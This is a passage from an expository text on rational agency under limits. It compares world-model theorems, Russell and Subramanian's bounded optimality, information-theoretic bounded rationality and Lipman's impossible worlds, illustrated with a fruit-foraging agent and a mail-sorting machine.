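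Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive and says it depends on two features of the goals. First, the goals refer to the true states of the world, not to the agent's percepts, so the forager can succeed without ever knowing it. If they referred only to percepts, a forager that always had the same percept could be optimal without knowing anything about the branch. Second, the goals have no deadline. If success were worth less the longer it took, wandering at random might no longer be the best policy, and the result could fail.

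The theorem is about what an agent must contain if it does well at these goals, not how it came by that information. The blindfolded forager's percepts are the same whatever p is, so it can't learn p from experience. It can raise the correct hand only if a designer, natural selection or training with access to the true states has built the answer in. Few agents would do well at these goals in a world where everything looks alike.

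The assumption that an agent can always get from any state to any other also rules out ordinary dangers. If a toxic fruit can kill the forager, death is a state it can't leave, and it may die before it finishes its twenty shakes.

Nayebi writes that, under partial observability, low regret does not imply that we can recover the world's true transition probabilities. This is compatible with Cifuentes's result because the two consider different goals. Nayebi's tests concern future percepts, which may be exactly the same in two worlds with different hidden workings. Cifuentes's goals concern the hidden states themselves, so an agent must get the hidden workings right to do well at them.

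### How the range of tasks decides the answer

| Work | What the agent must do well | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | choose under one fitness function at a time | an average fitness for each percept |
| Berke and colleagues | choose under many payoff functions with one map | usually a map that keeps amounts in order |
| Dalla Riva | estimate the values that a mixture of tasks assigns to worlds | a separate percept for each group of worlds that the tasks value alike |
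| Nayebi | bet on future percepts | a memory that separates histories that call for opposite bets |
| Cifuentes | achieve every goal of a given complexity about true states | choices that reveal the transition probabilities |

The arguments for the interface theory involve one fitness function at a time, while the theorems about world models cover large families of goals, so both can be right about the same agent. A forager that only decides whether to eat, and for which the penalty for eating toxic fruit is always 20, needs to know only that red fruit is worth eating and green fruit isn't. It would behave the same way if the probability that a red fruit is ripe were 0.7 or 0.95, so nobody could recover the actual probability of 0.8 from its choices.

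If the harm c from eating a toxic fruit varies, and the forager is told c each time, then eating a red fruit has an expected utility of 8 − 0.2c. The forager should eat when c is below 40 and leave the fruit when c is above 40. An observer who sees it switch at 40 can work out that its probability for "ripe" is 40/(10 + 40) = 0.8. A forager that uses Fitness-only and chooses well at every value of c must therefore contain this probability, which it didn't need when c was fixed.

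The agent still doesn't have to guess whether a particular red fruit is ripe, or perceive differences that never matter to any of its choices. So an agent with more tasks doesn't necessarily need a complete picture of the world.

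## Limits on computation

An agent can have all the information it needs and still act badly, because working out what the information implies takes time and memory. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone offers you £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. You only have to say "181 and 457", which follows from arithmetic you already know, but you almost certainly won't find the answer in time.

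The forager could have the same problem. Suppose the fruit has labels that are always right, and one reads "ripe if 82,717 has a factor between 150 and 200, otherwise toxic". Since 181 is a factor, the fruit is ripe in every world in the forager's cell, so the irreducible regret is zero and the forager should eat the fruit for +10. But if the forager tries 150, 151 and so on at one division per second, it needs 32 seconds to reach 181, and a bird may take the fruit first.

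An agent can also run out of memory. A robot that keeps track of 50 facts, each of which can be true or false whatever the others are, has to allow for 2^50 worlds, which is more than a quadrillion. In general, it needs a probability and a utility for each one. If the facts were statistically independent, 50 probabilities would be enough to calculate the probability of every world. But facts are often linked. For example, a window is more likely to be open on a warm day.

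An agent can often maximise expected utility without calculating it. In another of the textbook's examples, someone who has decided to walk to the shop for soap can usually keep walking. Stopping to calculate can even be the wrong choice. If an agent can turn left, turn right or sit down to work out which is better, and sitting down loses some utility, then one of the turns generally has a higher expected utility than sitting down. An ideal agent knows which turn that is, because it is already certain of everything its evidence implies, but a real agent often doesn't know.

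### Programs and machines

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian added the agent's program and machine to the model. The agent's actions change the environment's state, and the agent perceives that state through a perceptual filter, which is a perception map from states to percepts. The agent function, as in Russell and Norvig's textbook, is a policy that assigns an action to every sequence of percepts.

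The machine M runs a program l one time step at a time. At each step it takes the latest percept and the program's internal state, carries out a limited number of instructions, and produces a new internal state and an action. If the program hasn't reached a decision, the action may be to do nothing. Running l on M therefore produces an agent function, Agent(l, M), which includes any delays. The agent functions that M can realise form the set

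Feasible(M) = all agent functions f such that f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that M can run.

Feasibility is a stricter requirement than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually gives the right answer, but it is feasible on a given machine only if a program running on that machine gives the right answer at the right time.

Let V(f) be the expected utility of using f, averaged over the environments the agent might face. Russell and Subramanian then define two standards:

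- A *perfectly rational* agent has an agent function that maximises V(f) over all agent functions.
- A *bounded-optimal* agent has a program that maximises V(Agent(l, M)) over all programs that M can run.

Suppose that half of the labelled fruits are ripe, the bird always comes after ten seconds, and ten seconds of division finds the factor for one in five ripe fruits. Here are four programs the forager could run.

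| Program | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| eat at once | −5 |
| leave at once | 0 |
| try all 51 numbers, then decide | 0 |
| divide until just before the bird comes, and eat only if a factor turns up | +1 |

A perfectly rational forager would eat every ripe fruit immediately and score +5, but this machine can't run any program that does so. The last of the four programs is the best, even though it leaves a ripe fruit when it meets the label about 82,717, which is the wrong action given the percept. A program that ate whenever it ran out of time would do worse overall.

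### Why the best program matters more than the best action

We could instead ask the agent to find the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision. Russell and Subramanian trace this idea to the statistician I. J. Good. They object that choosing the best sequence of computations may take more work than solving the original problem. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, argue that the idea leads to an infinite regress. If an agent subtracts a penalty for thinking from the utility of each option, it must then maximise the result, which also takes thought and so requires a further penalty, and so on.

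Comparing whole programs avoids the regress because a designer can make the comparison in advance, so the agent doesn't have to. The designer doesn't need to add a separate penalty for thinking time, since a slow program already loses utility by acting late. For example, a chess program that searched every line of play to the end would choose perfect moves but lose on time. Some program can also always meet this standard. Russell and Subramanian consider chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory. This memory can hold only a finite number of different programs, 2^(2^26), so at least one of them has the best expected score under tournament rules.

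Feasible(M) restricts an agent's policies much as a perception map does. But a machine's limits can also make the best response to one percept depend on the response to another. If a program has room for a sophisticated response to red fruit or to green fruit, but not to both, the designer can't find the best program by choosing the response to each colour separately.

Limits on memory can also change how agents treat each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they play a fixed number of rounds and have no computational limits, their only equilibrium is to defect in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player's number of memory states is less than exponential in the number of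 rounds.

### Sorting mail against the clock

Russell and Subramanian use a model of a mail-sorting machine to show that a designer can sometimes find a bounded-optimal program. The machine reads the postcode on each letter and sends it to a bin. The right bin is worth 1, the wrong bin 0, and the reject bin something in between. The machine has to act when the next letter arrives. It can run several neural networks one after another, and when time is up it follows the most accurate network that has finished, or rejects the letter if none has.

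The best program runs a single network if there is no deadline but each second reduces the score by a fixed amount, or if the deadline is known, in which case it runs the most accurate network that will finish in time. If the deadline is unpredictable, running several networks can be better. Suppose a quick network takes 1 second and is right 60 percent of the time, while a slow one takes 5 seconds and is right 99 percent of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive after 2 seconds or after 10, and a rejected letter scores 0.2. Either network alone scores about 0.6. Running the quick one and then the slow one scores about 0.8, because the machine can use the quick network's answer if the next letter arrives after 2 seconds and the slow network's answer if it arrives after 10.

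Russell and Subramanian simulated forty networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. They assumed that accuracy rises with running time, from 59 percent after one second to 99 percent after five. The best sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters per minute, where the sequence outperformed the single network by about 7 percent on the same hardware. Its advantage grew when arrival times became more variable.

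This example is tractable because the programs are so simple. Russell and Subramanian think that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve with a wider range of programs, so they also define a weaker standard. A program is *asymptotically bounded optimal* if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well as any other program does on the original machine, in the worst case and for sufficiently complex environments. This is much easier to achieve. For example, a designer who doesn't know the deadline can combine the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, to run one after another. On a machine four times as fast, the combined program does at least as well as the program designed for the actual deadline.

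### Paying to depart from a default

Ortega and Braun's approach doesn't mention programs. The agent begins with a default, which gives each action a probability p₀(a) before the agent has considered the situation at hand. By thinking, it can change these to new probabilities p(a), but it pays for the change. It therefore maximises

F = the sum over actions of p(a) × u(a) − (1/β) × the sum over actions of p(a) × ln(p(a) / p₀(a)).

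The second sum is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from the default, which is zero if the agent keeps to its default and positive otherwise. Each unit of information subtracts 1/β units of utility, so thinking takes away less utility when β is high.

Ortega and colleagues justify this cost by comparing deliberation to a random search. If a share s of all options is acceptable, an agent that draws options at random needs 1/s draws on average. They require the cost to depend continuously on s, to fall as s rises, and to add up over stages, so that narrowing eight options to four and then to one has the same total cost as narrowing eight to one directly. Only a logarithm meets these conditions, so the cost is (1/β) × ln(1/s). This is a questionable measure of effort if every draw takes the same time, because a search that averages two million draws takes a million times as long as one that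 averages two, but its cost is only about 21 times as high.

To find the best probabilities, let

p\*(a) = p₀(a) × exp(β × u(a)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p₀(a) × exp(β × u(a)) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

u(a) = (1/β) × (ln(p\*(a) / p₀(a)) + ln Z).

If we substitute this for u(a) in F, the default probabilities cancel and leave

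F = (1/β) × ln Z − (1/β) × the sum over actions of p(a) × ln(p(a) / p\*(a)).

Z doesn't depend on p. The remaining sum is the divergence of p from p\*, which is never negative and is zero only if p equals p\*. F is therefore highest when p equals p\*, so each action's probability should be proportional to its default probability times exp(β × u(a)).

Suppose β is 0.1 and the forager by default eats or leaves with equal probability. Leaving has a utility of 0 and exp(0) is 1, so the forager eats with probability exp(0.1 × u) / (exp(0.1 × u) + 1), where u is the utility of eating, or its expected utility if the forager sees only colour.

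| What the forager responds to | Utility of eating | exp(0.1 × utility) | Probability of eating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ripe | +10 | 2.72 | 0.73 |
| toxic | −20 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| red | +4 | 1.49 | 0.60 |
| green | −14 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

In the top two rows, we assume that the forager can respond to ripeness itself. In both pairs, it is less likely to make a mistake when the mistake would lose more utility. As β approaches zero, it keeps to its default, and as β grows without limit, it always takes the best action. The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the utilities, so if we divided every utility by 30, we would need a β of 3 to describe the same behaviour.

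An agent can follow this rule without calculating every probability. It draws an action from its default, accepts it with probability exp(β × (u(a) − the highest utility available)), and otherwise draws again. With a ripe fruit, the forager always accepts "eat" and accepts "leave" 37 percent of the time, so it eats with probability 0.73, after an average of about 1.5 draws. Ortega and colleagues simulated this procedure with a million options and found that the length of the search depended on the proportion of good options, not on the total number of options. The procedure also fits their answer to the regress. They suppose that the agent tries to maximise utility until something interrupts it at a moment it can't foresee. To an observer, the agent seems to trade utility against the effort of thinking, but it never has to consider that effort.

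*Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* (Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues, 2015) shows that the returns to thinking can fall quickly. In one example, an agent has four ways to grasp a cup, two of which work well, one slightly better than the other. With one bit of information, the agent gets about 95 percent of the highest possible utility. It needs a second bit to get the last 5 percent, because most of that bit is used to choose between the two good grasps.

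### Choosing the default and the perception map

With an even default, the forager that sees colour averages about −0.2 per fruit before we subtract the penalty for thinking. Leaving every fruit would raise that average to 0, but the penalty would be 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9, per fruit. The forager's poor result is therefore largely due to the default.

Genewein and colleagues let the agent choose its default too. For a given pattern of behaviour, the average penalty for departing from the default is smallest when the default matches the overall frequency with which the agent takes each action. The penalty is then 1/β times the *mutual information* between worlds and actions, which measures how much an observer could learn about the world from the agent's action. The penalty is zero if the agent does the same thing in every world.

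With β at 0.1, the best default for the forager that sees colour is to leave every fruit, and departing from that default is never worthwhile. Until β rises above about 0.16, the forager treats red and green fruit the same, even though it can tell them apart perfectly well.

Partial merging is also possible. Genewein and colleagues describe a shop's computer that detects which of thirteen items a customer has bought and recommends another. The ideal recommendation, such as a laptop sleeve for someone who has bought a laptop, is worth 3. The best-selling item in the same category is worth 2.2, and the best-seller in a broader group, such as all electrical goods, is worth 1.6. When β is 1.3, the computer recommends the category's best-seller for most purchases. It treats a laptop and a monitor alike because one recommendation is fairly good for both. With a higher β it makes more specific recommendations,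 and as β approaches zero it responds to every purchase the same way.

The same reasoning applies to perception. Let W be the world, X the percept and A the action, and write I for mutual information. Genewein and colleagues choose the perception map and the policy together to maximise

expected utility − (1/β₁) × I(W; X) − (1/β₂) × I(X; A),

where 1/β₁ is the price of perceiving and 1/β₂ is the price of turning percepts into actions.

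Suppose a designer can give the forager any noiseless sense, with 1 unit of utility subtracted per bit and nothing subtracted for responding to percepts. A forager that distinguishes all four worlds uses 1.72 bits and gets 5 units before the subtraction, which leaves 3.28. A forager that distinguishes only ripe from toxic uses 1 bit and still gets 5, which leaves 4. It merges red-ripe with green-ripe, and red-toxic with green-toxic, because the worlds in each pair call for the same action. Refining a sense never lowers the best attainable value when nothing is subtracted for perception, but here it lowers the net value. If more than 5 units were subtracted per bit, the designer should give the forager no sense.

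Genewein and colleagues simulated an animal that meets small, medium-sized and large others. It should hunt the small and medium-sized ones and flee from the large ones, and it has special hunting methods that work better on particular kinds of small prey. They compared an optimised perception map with a sensor that reported size with some random error. When both used about 2 bits, the optimised map distinguished the different small animals but treated all medium-sized animals alike and all large animals alike. The animal achieved the highest possible expected utility with this map but not with the sensor. When the researchers multiplied the penalty on computation for choosing actions by ten, the optimised map distinguished only predators from prey. The animal then had an expected utility of about 3 with either the map or the sensor, but the map used less information.

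An optimised map therefore depends on what the agent can do with its percepts as well as on what it wants. It can also drop distinctions that affect utility if the gain from keeping them does not justify the computation they require. Such a map would always fail Dalla Riva's test for error-free perception. Genewein and colleagues found the maps in their simulations by repeatedly adjusting the map and the policy to fit each other, but they have no proof that this procedure always finds the best pair.

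### Worlds that could not exist

An agent is *logically omniscient* if it knows everything that follows from what it knows, as every agent does when knowledge means truth throughout a cell. *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman 1999) removes this assumption by adding impossible worlds. Its example is a person choosing between $100 and a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1 and otherwise contains $200. If the digit isn't 1, the box contains $200 in every consistent world, so under the standard model a rational person takes the box. Someone who prefers the $100 must think the box might be empty, and we can represent this only by including an impossible world in which the digit is 1.

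Lipman sees problems with the simplest approach, which is to add every inconsistent world to Savage's theory. The agent would need preferences over a vastly larger set of acts, which is an odd way to model someone with limited powers of reasoning. It would also need sensible preferences after learning contradictions, for example that envelope A contains $10 more than B, B contains $10 more than C, and C contains $10 more than A. Savage suspected that any attempt to drop logical omniscience from his theory would lead to paradox.

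Lipman starts with consistent worlds, ordinary acts and the agent's preferences after each consistent set of statements it might learn. Two sets of statements are logically equivalent if they are true in the same possible worlds. If the agent's preferences depend on which of two equivalent sets it learns, it has failed to recognise the equivalence. Lipman then adds an impossible world in which one set is true and the other isn't. The added worlds are derived from the agent's preferences, as probabilities and utilities are in Savage's theory.

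The agent then ranks acts by their *extended expected utility*, which averages utilities over possible and impossible worlds given what the agent has learned. Each act keeps its usual result in the possible worlds, and the theorist assigns its results in the impossible ones. Lipman proves that preferences can be represented this way only if they meet two conditions, which are also sufficient under a mild additional assumption. First, after the agent learns any set of statements, a utility function must be able to represent its ranking of acts. Second, the relation "at least as informative to the agent as" must be consistent. If A is at least as informative as B, and B as C, then A must be at least as informative as C. A must also be at least as informative as a set of statements exactly when it is at least as informative as each statement in the set.

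Suppose the forager assigns a probability of 0.4 to the impossible world in which 82,717 has no factor between 150 and 200. Eating the fruit then has an extended expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, so the forager leaves it. On Lipman's account, the −2 represents the forager's preferences. It can't be a long-run average for this label, because the fruit is ripe every time and eating it always brings +10. It could be a long-run average over different labels that the forager finds equally hard. If six in ten of those fruits are ripe, a forager that ate them all would average −2. But someone would have to decide which problems count as equally hard, and the average would depend on that choice.

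### Three ways to model the same limit

| | What it holds fixed | What it optimises | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Subramanian | the machine, the utility and the range of environments | the program | finding the best program may be harder than the agent's own problem |
| Ortega and colleagues; Genewein and colleagues | the utilities and the price of information | the probabilities of actions, and sometimes the default and the perception map | a single price has to stand for every kind of limit |
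| Lipman | the agent's preferences after each set of statements | nothing, since the theorist looks for worlds, probabilities and utilities that fit | it excludes agents that run out of time to think |

Lipman reports that many people object to models in which agents handle their limits in the best possible way, because this seems to require solving a harder problem than the one the agent couldn't solve. The objection is a minor one when bounded optimality is a goal for designers, who may have months to find a program that must act within seconds. It is more serious when we use bounded optimality to predict what animals or people do, because we can't assume that evolution or learning has found the best program. Russell and Subramanian add that a learning agent with too little memory may never settle on one best program and may have to keep rewriting itself.

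Ortega and colleagues explicitly assume that all the factors limiting deliberation reduce to one parameter, β. This simplifies the mathematics, but an agent short of time may fail in different ways from one short of memory, and a single β can't represent the difference. Working out the model's answer can also take more effort than the agent saves. Genewein and colleagues' basic method evaluates the utility of every action in every world, whereas finding the best action for one world requires only the utilities in that world. Drawing and rejecting actions at random avoids some of this work.

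Lipman avoids the regress because his model only describes the agent's preferences, so the agent has no calculation to perform. But his conditions exclude many agents that have a fixed amount of time. Suppose the forager has time for only one step of reasoning. It can work out B from A, and C from B, but it can't get from A to C. For this forager, A is at least as informative as B, and B is at least as informative as C, but A isn't at least as informative as C, which violates Lipman's condition. He acknowledges this limit and that different sets of impossible worlds can represent the same preferences. His model can therefore describe a forager that doesn't recognise that 181 is a factor of 82,717, but it can't represent how another 22 seconds of division would have changed the forager's choice.
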